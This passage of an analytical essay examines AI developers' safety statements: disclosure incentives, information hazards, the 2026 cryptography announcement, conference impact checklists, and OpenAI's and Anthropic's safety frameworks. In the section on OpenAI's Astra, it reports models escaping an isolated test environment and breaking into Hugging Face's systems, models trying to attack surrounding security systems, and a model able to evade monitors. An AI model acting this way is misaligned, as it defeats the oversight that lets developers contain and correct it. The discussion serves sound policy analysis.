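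The outside researchers found some reasons to worry. In one group of readers, 72% judged articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. Another team showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for their ideology. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought was too low to rely on.

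OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November. *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing and said it couldn't be aware of every threat. Readers had rated the full model's writing only slightly more credible than the August version's, which was another reason to think that releasing it wouldn't add much danger.

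None of this settles whether OpenAI was seeking publicity. A worried company and one that only wanted headlines could have behaved the same way on the day of the announcement. OpenAI's behavior over the next nine months is more informative, because a company that only wanted headlines would have had little reason to keep paying for studies after the headlines faded. But the studies weren't very expensive for OpenAI, and they also helped it influence how other groups released their models.

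OpenAI and Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, later disagreed about what the episode had meant. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI described its approach to GPT-2 as treating the systems of the day with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and linked this caution to its old belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. Brundage replied that this belief had nothing to do with it. He argued that releasing the model gradually and learning at each step was just what OpenAI now recommended. According to Nolan, Brundage feared that the company was setting up a burden of proof under which people would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before they could act on a concern.

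In April 2026, Anthropic declined to release its Claude Mythos Preview model because it was too good at finding flaws in software. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that Anthropic gave selected partners access so they could prepare their defences, and published a 244-page system card. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus revived the old accusation in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. He pointed out that three people who signed the GPT-2 announcement had gone on to Anthropic, and accused them of repeating the same "Scare, hype, release" routine for seven years.

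Marcus is right that the two announcements look similar, but the second was harder to fake. Anthropic sells access to its models, so keeping its best one from most customers meant giving up sales. Its partners could also check whether the model found real flaws in their software.

### How a signal can bind its sender

The best reply to the sceptics is that a company's motives matter less once other people can check what it does. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has described several kinds of costly signal in AI. One is "tying hands", in which the sender makes a public commitment that has little downside at first but would be damaging to break. Suppose a company promises to withdraw its model after an attack, purely to impress investors. If the attack happens and the model stays online, reporters can quote the promise and the investors can be angry. A law that punished broken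 promises would give the company more reason to keep its word.

Other signals on CSET's list cost money upfront or for as long as they last. A company might build expensive testing facilities before it needs them, or agree to let outsiders verify its work year after year. These signals are harder to fake with a single announcement.

A precise promise isn't enough if nobody outside can see whether the company keeps it. OpenAI once committed 20% of its computing power to a team working on the long-term risks of superintelligent AI. In 2024, about six people familiar with the team told *Fortune* that it had never received the promised computing power. Without them, the public might never have known, because it couldn't see how OpenAI divided up its computers.

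When outsiders can verify what a company publishes, even companies with unflattering results may disclose them. Sobel describes the reasoning, and a second invented example illustrates it. Four companies test how often their monitoring catches sabotage by their own AI, and the results are 90%, 70%, 50% and 20%. Each company can stay silent but can't publish a false figure. The company with 90% publishes. Readers now assume that a silent company scores about 47%, the average of the other three, so the company with 70% does better by publishing too. That lowers the average for the remaining two to 35%, so the company with 50% also publishes. Only the company with 20% stays silent, and readers can guess that its result is poor.

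This works only if readers know that every company has a result to publish. A company that has never run the test may honestly say it has nothing to disclose, and it may look the same as one hiding a bad score.

Some facts are also much easier to prove than others. Sobel points out that a pianist can prove that she plays well by playing, but can't prove that she plays badly, because she might be doing it on purpose. Similarly, a company can show that its model can break into a computer by letting it do so. Showing that a model can't is much harder, since a low score might only mean that the testers didn't get its best performance.

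## The view that publishing can do harm or is asked of the wrong people

Sceptics think safety statements achieve very little, but other critics think they can make things worse. Some worry that describing a danger helps people cause it, or that a company that admits to a danger will lose customers or end up in court. Others argue that companies will stop looking for bad news if they have to publish it. Critics also say that most research is harmless, and that researchers are bad at predicting what other people will do with it.

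### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the first problem in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

Bostrom described many types of information hazard, and three matter most here. Specific data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. So can a general idea without any details, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Drawing attention to something can also be dangerous, even if anyone could already have looked it up. An attacker has a huge number of possible methods to search through, and experts who worry in public about one of them shorten the search.

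A company can easily cut dangerous data from a safety statement, but it is harder to avoid drawing attention to a danger, since that is much of the statement's purpose. If a company writes that its model could help an amateur modify a particular virus, amateurs learn which virus to ask about. Ideas are also hard to cut, and EleutherAI attributed nearly all the damage from GPT-3 to an idea.

The usual compromise is to publish the reasoning but withhold the methods. Two companies tried this in December 2026 for a danger that affects almost everyone who uses the internet.

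### The cryptography statement

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps things like passwords and payments secret. The companies wrote that the weaknesses had always existed, posed no immediate threat to the public, and did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers.

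The companies covered several parts of a good safety statement in five paragraphs, but they gave no evidence and no stopping condition. They said they run these tests to learn what a model can do before releasing it and to give defenders time to act. They argued that labs outside the United States could also make such discoveries. They listed safeguards, including tighter security around their most capable models, and promised to switch their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

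They also withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The dates could help a rival figure out how capable a model it would need to repeat the work.

The American government heard first, and the companies consulted it on what to disclose and when. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private conversations had been going on since the summer and that Google had reported similar but more limited progress. It also reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This is much more informative than the word "weaknesses". It describes no method, but it would tell a rival that the goal was within reach, so it isn't obvious that the companies should have published it.

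Other governments and companies found out later. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles a lot of internet traffic, wrote that his company had received a briefing too. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes his advice to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two very common kinds of cryptography.

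### How governments and markets reacted

The public first heard about the discoveries on 2 December, from the American government, not the companies. Three agencies announced that there was no immediate and widespread threat. On the same day, one of them, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries part of "a significant threat" and urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their switch to the new standards. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two messages, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026).

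The next day, a senior British official confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He declined to say which algorithms it affected, told people not to worry about their bank accounts, and kept Britain's end-of-2030 deadline for its highest-priority systems. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Australian agencies and eight large technology companies also called for a faster switch.

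Bitcoin uses elliptic curves to prove who owns each coin, and nobody had officially said whether the weaknesses affected those curves. On 3 December Bitcoin's price fell from more than $59,000 to about $51,000 before recovering slightly, according to CBS News' *Bitcoin is tanking amid rising quantum computing risks. Here's why*. By 5 December it had fallen as low as about $41,400. It rose to $44,600 after the companies published their statement, according to 凤凰网's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CoinDesk story. But The Rupture Brief reports that the rally was over by mid-afternoon.

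The companies' statement can't have caused the first fall, which came two days earlier. Many traders had also borrowed money to buy bitcoin, and forced sales made the fall steeper. The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) notes that traders were watching interest rates too. Still, the timing makes it likely that the warning caused much of the damage.

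Vagueness also probably made the panic worse. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes an "information vacuum" that people online filled with increasingly dire guesses, including that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. The investor Martin Shkreli claimed that OpenAI had found a way for ordinary computers to solve the relevant problems as efficiently as quantum computers, but two of OpenAI's research staff denied it.

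Denials like this are also risky, because each one rules out a possibility. If a company denies every false rumour but stays silent about a true one, its silence reveals that the rumour is true. A company that wants to keep a secret therefore has to decide early which questions it will refuse to answer, including the ones it would like to answer.

The compromise worked fairly well here because defenders didn't need the missing details. Whichever algorithm is weak, the remedy is to switch to the new standards. With other dangers, withholding details could hurt defenders much more. If a model found a way to make one virus deadlier, a vaccine maker couldn't prepare without knowing which virus.

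Anthropic also didn't treat all its discoveries the same way. On 30 November it had published research on possible weaknesses in some of the new post-quantum cryptography. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser explained that attacking real systems this way would take an astronomically powerful quantum computer (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Publishing the research helped other cryptographers check the standards and gave attackers nothing they could use soon. Information hazards can justify withholding some findings, but they don't justify a company saying nothing about its work.

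### Whether candour gets punished

One commenter on Peter Barnett's model statement worried that the first company to be candid about catastrophic risk would lose customers. A company might fear this even if its rivals privately agree about the danger.

Suppose two AI companies have 50 customers each. If one admits that its technology could kill everyone and the other keeps quiet, 20 customers switch to the quiet one. If both admit it, switching is pointless, but five of each company's customers give up AI altogether.

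| | The rival keeps quiet | The rival is candid |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps quiet | 50 customers | 70 customers |
| The company is candid | 30 customers | 45 customers |

Whatever its rival does, each company keeps more customers by staying quiet. If both were candid, they would lose only five each, but neither can bring about that outcome alone.

Real customers may not behave like this. Someone choosing an AI system for a hospital might prefer a supplier that admits what can go wrong. Many customers might ignore the warning, because they face about the same risk of catastrophe whichever company they pay.

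Publishing can also create legal risk. On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite cyberattacks and other harmful actions by AI systems, as well as the companies' own acknowledgments that their technology could someday destroy humanity.

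The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair competition. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they list five practices they consider unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence. Jakub Pachocki may have made their case easier when he explained why OpenAI was pursuing recursive self-improvement. The plaintiffs also complain that no other industry is allowed to treat the development of unsafe products "as inevitable", which is close to the reason Jeff Clune gave for starting Recursive.

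A day after the plaintiffs filed the suit, no court had ruled on it and no defendant had filed a response, so it isn't evidence that courts will punish candour. But a company's lawyers might still advise executives to write less even when they expect to win, because a weak case also costs money to fight.

Publishing nothing about its risks wouldn't necessarily have kept a company out of this suit. Anthropic publishes long reports on its risks, and the plaintiffs want the same thing from it as from the other four companies. They also cite incidents, which a company can't undo by publishing less. Reassuring the public has legal risks too, since US states have sued over misleading safety claims.

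People who want outsiders to be able to hold builders to account should expect them to use what builders publish. If a company is endangering the public, a lawsuit that quotes its warnings may be appropriate. It would be unfair, though, if a candid company lost in court while a quiet one taking the same risk escaped. The best protection against that is to require both to disclose the danger.

### Choosing not to look

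In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell showed that requiring companies to disclose what they know about a product's risks can lead them to find out less.

A hypothetical company sells $100 million of AI services a month and could test its model for a dangerous flaw. The test has a 20% chance of finding one. Publishing a good result would raise monthly sales to $110 million, and publishing a bad one would cut them to $60 million.

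If the company has to publish whatever it finds, its average sales after testing are 80% of 110 plus 20% of 60, which is $100 million. It would sell just as much without the test, so it has no commercial reason to pay for one. Suppose instead that the company can withhold a bad result, and that customers don't buy less when it says nothing, because they can't tell whether it ran the test. Its average sales rise to 80% of 110 plus 20% of 100, or $108 million, so it will run the test if it costs less than $8 million.

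When disclosure is voluntary, the public hears less of what the company knows, but the company knows more and may fix a flaw that it would otherwise never have found. Polinsky and Shavell concluded that voluntary disclosure is sometimes better for society for this reason. They also found that the difference between voluntary and mandatory disclosure disappears if a company has to pay for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. That exception wouldn't cover a catastrophe that killed millions of people, because even the richest AI company couldn't pay for it.

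Patent law offers some evidence that people avoid knowledge that could hurt them. American courts can triple the damages if a company knowingly used someone else's invention. Mark Lemley and Ragesh Tangri reported in *Ending Patent Law's Willfulness Game* (2003) that lawyers regularly advised their clients not to read patents, even though patents are published so that other people can learn from them.

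There is much less evidence from AI. If the Midas Project is right about OpenAI's missing loss-of-control assessment, the commitment to publish the assessment may have made OpenAI less willing to do it, but the company may simply have been in a hurry.

The cryptography discoveries suggest another way that reporting findings could discourage companies from looking for them. VandeHei reports that after the companies told the government what they had found, the Trump administration asked them to pause that work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, relays a Reuters report that all three companies paused. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that on 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for the pause.

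If VandeHei is right, companies that looked for a danger and promptly reported it then had to stop looking. There may have been a good reason for the pause. But another company deciding whether to test its own model's code-breaking ability would have to consider that reporting a discovery could end the research. Goldwasser argues that companies can be cautious about disclosing discoveries without slowing the research, since adversaries may find the same weaknesses anyway. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she isn't neutral, but her distinction between disclosure and discovery is useful.

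The simplest way to stop companies from avoiding tests that might produce bad news is to require the tests as well as the report. This works for dangers that regulators already know how to test for. For newer dangers, companies could list the tests they considered and didn't run, or let outsiders choose some of the tests. Many companies also have their own reasons to test, because a model that sabotages research would hurt its developer first.

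### Researchers as forecasters

The objection about poor forecasting applies more strongly to academics, who may have to write about the social effects of a theorem shortly before a deadline. Companies can at least hire people to study the dangers of their models.

Prunkl and colleagues listed several obstacles to writing a good impact statement for NeurIPS. The effects of research are inherently difficult to predict, and the field had no recognised best practice for predicting them. Researchers also have biases, face pressure from their institutions and colleagues, and could spend the time on something else. Someone who invents a faster way to recognise objects in images can't know whether more people will use it to find tumours or to follow protesters, and a computer science degree doesn't teach them to predict this. Prunkl and colleagues still thought the requirement could be worthwhile,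 and recommended better guidance and stronger incentives to take it seriously.

Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed NeurIPS authors about having to write broader impact statements in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020). Some valued the chance to reflect, while others found the requirement a burden or doubted that they were qualified to meet it. The survey was small, and people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer.

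In *"That's important, but..."*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) later interviewed 20 computer science researchers about the unintended consequences of their work. The researchers generally thought it was important to consider these consequences but rarely did so. The main barriers were the lack of a formal process and academic incentives to publish quickly, which suggests that ability isn't the main obstacle. Requiring a statement could help with the first barrier, but it might make the pressure to publish quickly feel worse.

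Writing these statements is a real but modest burden. NeurIPS received more than 9,000 papers in 2020. If each statement took two hours, authors spent about nine years of full-time work on them in total, a small fraction of the time they spent on the papers. Boilerplate is probably the bigger problem. If thousands of harmless papers include a stock paragraph, readers learn to skip it and may miss the few statements that matter.

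This objection is much weaker against developers who already know the danger. A team training a model to find software flaws can see that criminals might want it without predicting the future of society. The team may misjudge how likely an attack is, but it can explain what it tested and what would make it stop the project.

### Comparing the remedies

Critics and supporters have suggested several ways to keep the benefits of safety statements while avoiding some of these problems.

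Redaction is the most direct answer to information hazards, but readers need to know the rule behind it. Anthropic and OpenAI explained what kinds of details about cryptography they were withholding, but not what would lead them to publish those details later. Security researchers often set a deadline. Google's Project Zero, for example, has long given software makers 90 days to repair a flaw before it publishes the details. Ninety days would be far too short to replace cryptography across the internet, but the companies could have promised to name the algorithms once a certain share of important systems had replaced them.

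A company can also tell a government or an outside reviewer more than it tells the public. This keeps dangerous details from attackers and an honest company's admissions from its customers. When the information goes to a government, it matters a lot who receives it. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it could benefit from a weakness that other countries haven't fixed. In this case, though, it urged a quick switch, which counts against that suspicion. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without telling the public, and compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". If builders owe an explanation to the people they endanger, a private briefing isn't a substitute. Reviewers who can publish their own conclusions, as METR does, are a better way to inform those people.

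Simultaneous publication is meant to stop the first candid company from losing customers. In the example with two companies, each keeps 45 customers if they publish together. But either could still get 70 by staying quiet at the last moment, so an informal promise isn't enough, and a law would work better. A single text that every company signs also removes the temptation, and the cryptography statement shows that close competitors can agree on one. But a shared text doesn't let readers compare the companies. Nobody could tell from the cryptography statement whether Anthropic or OpenAI had made the more serious discovery or was guarding it better.

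Limiting the duty to projects above a hazard threshold would spare most academics. The threshold shouldn't depend only on developers' own tests, because they could escape the duty by not testing. Computing power and subject matter are harder to manipulate. A rule based on computing power would cover the largest language models but miss many small biological models from universities, few of which report any safeguards. A rule covering every model trained on the sequences of dangerous viruses would catch some of these smaller models. It would also give developers a reason to leave out such sequences, as Evo 2's developers did with some of them. Using both rules would burden far fewer people than NeurIPS did in 2020, and would probably miss fewer dangerous projects than either rule alone.

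## Does writing a statement change what the builders do?

Writing a safety statement changes what builders do if it leads them to alter, delay, restrict or drop a project. Suppose a team is about to release a model that finds flaws in software. While listing in its statement who might misuse the model, the team realises that it can't tell a hospital's security staff from a criminal, so it decides to vet customers before giving them access. If the team had decided on vetting a month earlier, writing the statement would not have changed the project, but the published text could be identical.

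Comparing developers who write statements with those who don't is also misleading, because careful developers are more likely to write them. Suppose that 60% of 100 careful developers and 10% of 100 careless ones restrict access to risky models, whether or not they write a statement. If 70 of the careful developers and 20 of the careless ones write one, 49% of the writers restrict access, compared with 24% of the others, even though writing has no effect in this example.

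Nobody has run a randomised trial that assigns some AI companies to write safety frameworks, which would avoid the problem, so the available evidence is weaker. Builders can report what changed their minds, though they may flatter themselves. Dates can show whether a decision came before or after the document. The most informative cases are those where following the document would seriously set the company back, because the company must then accept the setback, ignore the document or rewrite it.

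### From an impact statement to a checklist

Authors wrote their 2020 NeurIPS impact statements late in their projects, so any effect would mostly appear in their next ones. But studies of the statements have mostly analysed the text, which can't show what the authors did next.

After a year, the conference replaced the separate statement with a checklist covering the work's limitations, whether other people could reproduce it, and its possible harm to society. Programme chairs Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they wrote about it. Authors could discuss harm wherever it fitted best in the paper. The discussion now counted towards the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine.

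The chairs hoped to reach authors earlier than the statement had, so they put the checklist into the template for papers, where authors would see the questions while they could still act on them. But they told authors that answering "no" to some questions was fine and "not a grounds for rejection". They had a sensible reason, since authors who expect to be punished for admitting a problem will hide it. NeurIPS (2026) still gives reviewers for one of its tracks much the same advice.

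The current checklist asks whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. Authors can answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" (the work has no effect on society), and they are supposed to explain a "no" or an "N/A". The explanation can contain very little. *COMPASS* (Nguyen, Van and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to get language models to turn problems such as scheduling into working code. The researchers answered "no" and explained that the paper doesn't include a dedicated discussion of its effects, which only repeats the answer. To a later question about safeguards they answered "N/A", because they weren't releasing a high-risk model.

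*Differentiable Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Predicting Cellular Responses to Gene Perturbation* (2026) gives almost the same explanation, although it is about biology, where readers might be more curious about misuse. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, points to a benefit, making it harder for researchers to fish for impressive results, and then states that it "did not address any negative societal impacts".

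*Mechanistic Critics for Sample-Efficient NPU Design-Space Exploration* (2026), a paper on designing AI chips, has the oddest answer. It answers "no" and then names two harms it could have discussed: wider use of AI systems that need a lot of computing power, and hardware decisions that rely too heavily on simulations. Moving those few words into the paper would have been enough for a "yes".

These four papers show what the rules allow, but not how often authors take advantage of them, and none of the four looks especially dangerous. NeurIPS doesn't expect the inventors of a general method to list everything someone might do with it. Under its guidelines, for example, a paper presenting a better algorithm for training neural networks needn't mention that the algorithm could help people make deepfakes faster.

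A larger study suggests that many authors pass over these questions. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) covers 3,124 papers from EMNLP 2025, a big conference on language technology with a similar checklist. Authors complied with the questions about reproducibility much more often than with those about ethics and society, and most dismissed the risks of their work, even though they apparently knew that the conference would publish their answers. Reviewers care whether they can trust a result, so skipping reproducibility may count against an author, but skipping the question about risk probably has no consequences.

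### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review requires researchers who apply for certain AI grants to write a short statement about the risks their project could pose to society and how they will design the work to reduce them. A panel of academics from several fields reads the statement, sends comments, and can ask for a written response or a meeting. The researchers can't receive the money until they have completed the process.

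*ESR* (2021) describes the first year, in which the panel reviewed 41 proposals. In a follow-up survey, 58% of researchers felt that the process had influenced the design of their project, as did 67% of those who had gone back and forth with the panel. All participants were willing to go through it again.

The two percentages are surprisingly close. If the review had influenced only researchers who went back and forth with the panel, about 87% of respondents would have to have done so for the overall figure to reach 58%. More likely, some researchers changed their plans just from writing the statement or reading the first comments.

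One case shows how modest the influence can be. After meeting a member of the panel, a team explained how it would protect people's data, but didn't discuss what could go wrong once a company began selling the technology. The team then promised that every paper from the project would explain how the design protected privacy and why this mattered, hoping to influence how others built such systems. The panel thought this was enough for the level of risk. The promise may do some good, but it covers what the team will write, so the team could keep it without changing the technology.

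The survey also has weaknesses. The researchers judged their own projects, no comparison group skipped the review, and people have reason to be polite about a process that controls their funding. "Influenced" could mean a new research question or an extra paragraph. Still, if the true figure were only half as high, more than a quarter of projects would have changed, and nobody has shown a similar effect for the NeurIPS statement. Stanford's researchers could change their plans easily because they hadn't started, and they had to satisfy reviewers who could hold up their funding.

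A company could copy this by having its teams write a statement before each big training run and submit it to someone who could withhold the computing power. Safety frameworks apply roughly the same idea, since a company's leaders choose the conditions for stopping before they have spent heavily on a dangerous model.

### OpenAI and Astra, July to September 2026

OpenAI published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. The second version (2025) sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

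OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, even if it doesn't plan a release. Until it has specified which safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model, it must "halt further development".

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then reviewed the jobs one by one and let them resume when it judged them secure.

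In the first week of August, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported his remark on Friday, 7 August. It also reported that OpenAI had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing.

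OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) came out the same Friday. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training and testing.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It was still holding back its largest planned run, and many research jobs were waiting for a more secure system. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring a model added about 20% to the computing power that model used.

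OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model and judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. Two days later it released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra, but limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a smaller group.

OpenAI had some evidence that Astra was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It used the July incident to build a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. With the usual safeguards off, Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But OpenAI credits long-running research for Astra's better behaviour, so the improvement can't all be due to the pause. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors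 when testers told it to.

### The framework's part in the pause

OpenAI's own explanations differ. On 18 August it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) added that the framework had committed the company to pausing once a model reached Critical. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused training "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to harden its systems. These explanations could both be true, but the incident deserves slightly more weight because following a policy looks better than responding to an accident.

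The timing also suggests that the incident caused the slowdown. OpenAI had stopped many research jobs, and Dalton had described the slowdown, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. A source told Axios that the incident had started a broader change in how AI companies thought about scaling up safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

| What OpenAI did | Did the framework call for it? | Could the July incident alone explain it? |
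|---|---|---|
| Stopped research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access | No, because OpenAI hadn't yet flagged a model as possibly Critical | Yes |
| Paused some training for two weeks | Yes, for a Critical model | Probably |
| Paused Astra work that didn't meet the new security rules | Yes | Only in part |
| Held back its largest run until 28 August | Yes, for a Critical model | Only in part |
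| Announced on 7 August that Astra might be Critical | No, its promises to disclose concern major releases | No |

The incident probably explains most of the urgency. The framework's clearest contribution was to make OpenAI single out Astra, a model that had nothing to do with the break-in. Without a written level called Critical, OpenAI could have repaired the test environment that failed and carried on with its next model. Instead, it gave Astra its strictest security and extended its monitoring as soon as it thought the model might be Critical.

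OpenAI's framework also lets it lower its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It has to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI doesn't seem to have used this clause, since it didn't invoke it in any of its announcements about Astra.

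A strict reader could still accuse OpenAI of breaking the rule. In April 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached Critical before the update. OpenAI therefore worked out its standards under pressure while it continued smaller-scale training. By 18 August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI could reply that the halt had to last only until it specified adequate safeguards, and that it specified some within days. On either reading, the rule changed what OpenAI did, but OpenAI decided how much.

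Anthropic is a rough comparison. It had also found that its models had broken into real systems during tests, but it no longer had a commitment to pause. In August it said its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By September it had reported slowing part of its own training as well. So OpenAI, which had a written rule, acted first. This is only weak evidence that the rule mattered, because it comes from two companies with different models and different accidents.

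### Anthropic's last-minute change

Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if a model reached a certain level of ability before the required safeguards were in place.

The first big test came in May 2025, when Anthropic introduced protections called ASL-3, which were meant to stop its models from helping people make chemical or biological weapons and to prevent theft of the models' parameters. About a week before announcing them, Anthropic loosened the security requirement. Greenblatt pointed out that the company no longer had to protect the parameters from employees with any access to the systems that process them.

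Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt wasn't so sure, because outsiders didn't know how many employees had that access. He appreciated the protections but complained that lowering the standard at the last minute "isn't how safety policies are supposed to work".

One reader thought the episode confirmed that such policies are for show, and that a company will rewrite one as soon as it gets in the way of a release. Greenblatt partly agreed. He expected Anthropic's leaders to do whatever they thought best, editing the policy if necessary, but he didn't expect them to deliberately break a clear procedural rule. On that view, the policy can make a bad decision slower and more awkward but can't prevent it.

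Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, says that some people at the company believed the ASL-3 security requirement covered theft by sophisticated technical employees with authorised access, while others thought the company was aiming lower. He considers the more demanding goal unrealistic in the time they had. Rob Bensinger had argued that writing down a plan exposes this kind of disagreement, but this one lasted a long time in a written policy, perhaps because nobody had to resolve it until the requirement was about to apply.

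### What the old policy achieved

The same policy provides some of the best evidence that a written commitment can change a company's behaviour. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous chemical and biological requests. Karnofsky believes that without this policy or one very like it, Anthropic's models would have been easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safety rules.

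Karnofsky's explanation is mostly about office politics. Strong filters affect many departments: engineers have to build them into the product and keep them running cheaply, and someone has to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters block. Each department has its own priorities, and some staff may doubt that the danger is real. A written goal with the leadership's support gave everyone a reason to cooperate, and one official was responsible for following up. He isn't certain that this particular goal deserved so much effort. The policy also didn't guarantee good execution, as Anthropic's unfiltered conversations with contractors showed.

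Anthropic also wrote a report in May 2025 explaining why it thought the new protections met its standard. Karnofsky worked on it and found that gathering the information in one place made the biggest weaknesses easier to see. After Anthropic published the report, when someone proposed changing the filters or exempting a customer from them, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. The company could still go ahead, but it needed a reason it was willing to put in writing.

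Karnofsky works for Anthropic and helped develop the idea of safety frameworks, so he has an interest in their success. But he also describes where the policy failed, and his specific examples are more persuasive than a general claim that the company takes its commitments seriously.

### Why Anthropic gave up the commitment to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and turned many of the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. It kept a more modest set of promises that don't depend on what its rivals do. It also added the risk reports and a public list of nonbinding safety goals, and will grade its own progress towards those goals.

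Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change:

- It had become hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But even a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high.
- Governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in AI safety. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade them and other companies to act, and this mostly hadn't happened.
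- One company might be unable to meet the later requirements alone. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have solved its problem quietly by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it decided this would go against the spirit of the policy.

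Karnofsky adds that the old requirements had begun to distort safety work. Staff preparing for the higher levels faced goals that they saw no way to reach in time. They could gamble on long shots, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirements wouldn't apply for a while. The commitment to pause also gave the people assessing the models an enormous incentive to conclude that a model hadn't crossed one of the higher thresholds, because the company might have to stop if they concluded that it had. Karnofsky doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure himself.

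If he is right, the written commitment changed what people did, but partly for the worse. The mechanism resembles the one Polinsky and Shavell described for product risks, where people look less hard for a fact when finding it would hurt them. The argument is also convenient for a company that wants to keep going. Anthropic could instead have relieved the pressure on its staff by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

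GovAI's researchers disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They still thought that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the promise would have damaged the company's reputation. An actual pause would also have been a credible warning to everyone else. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

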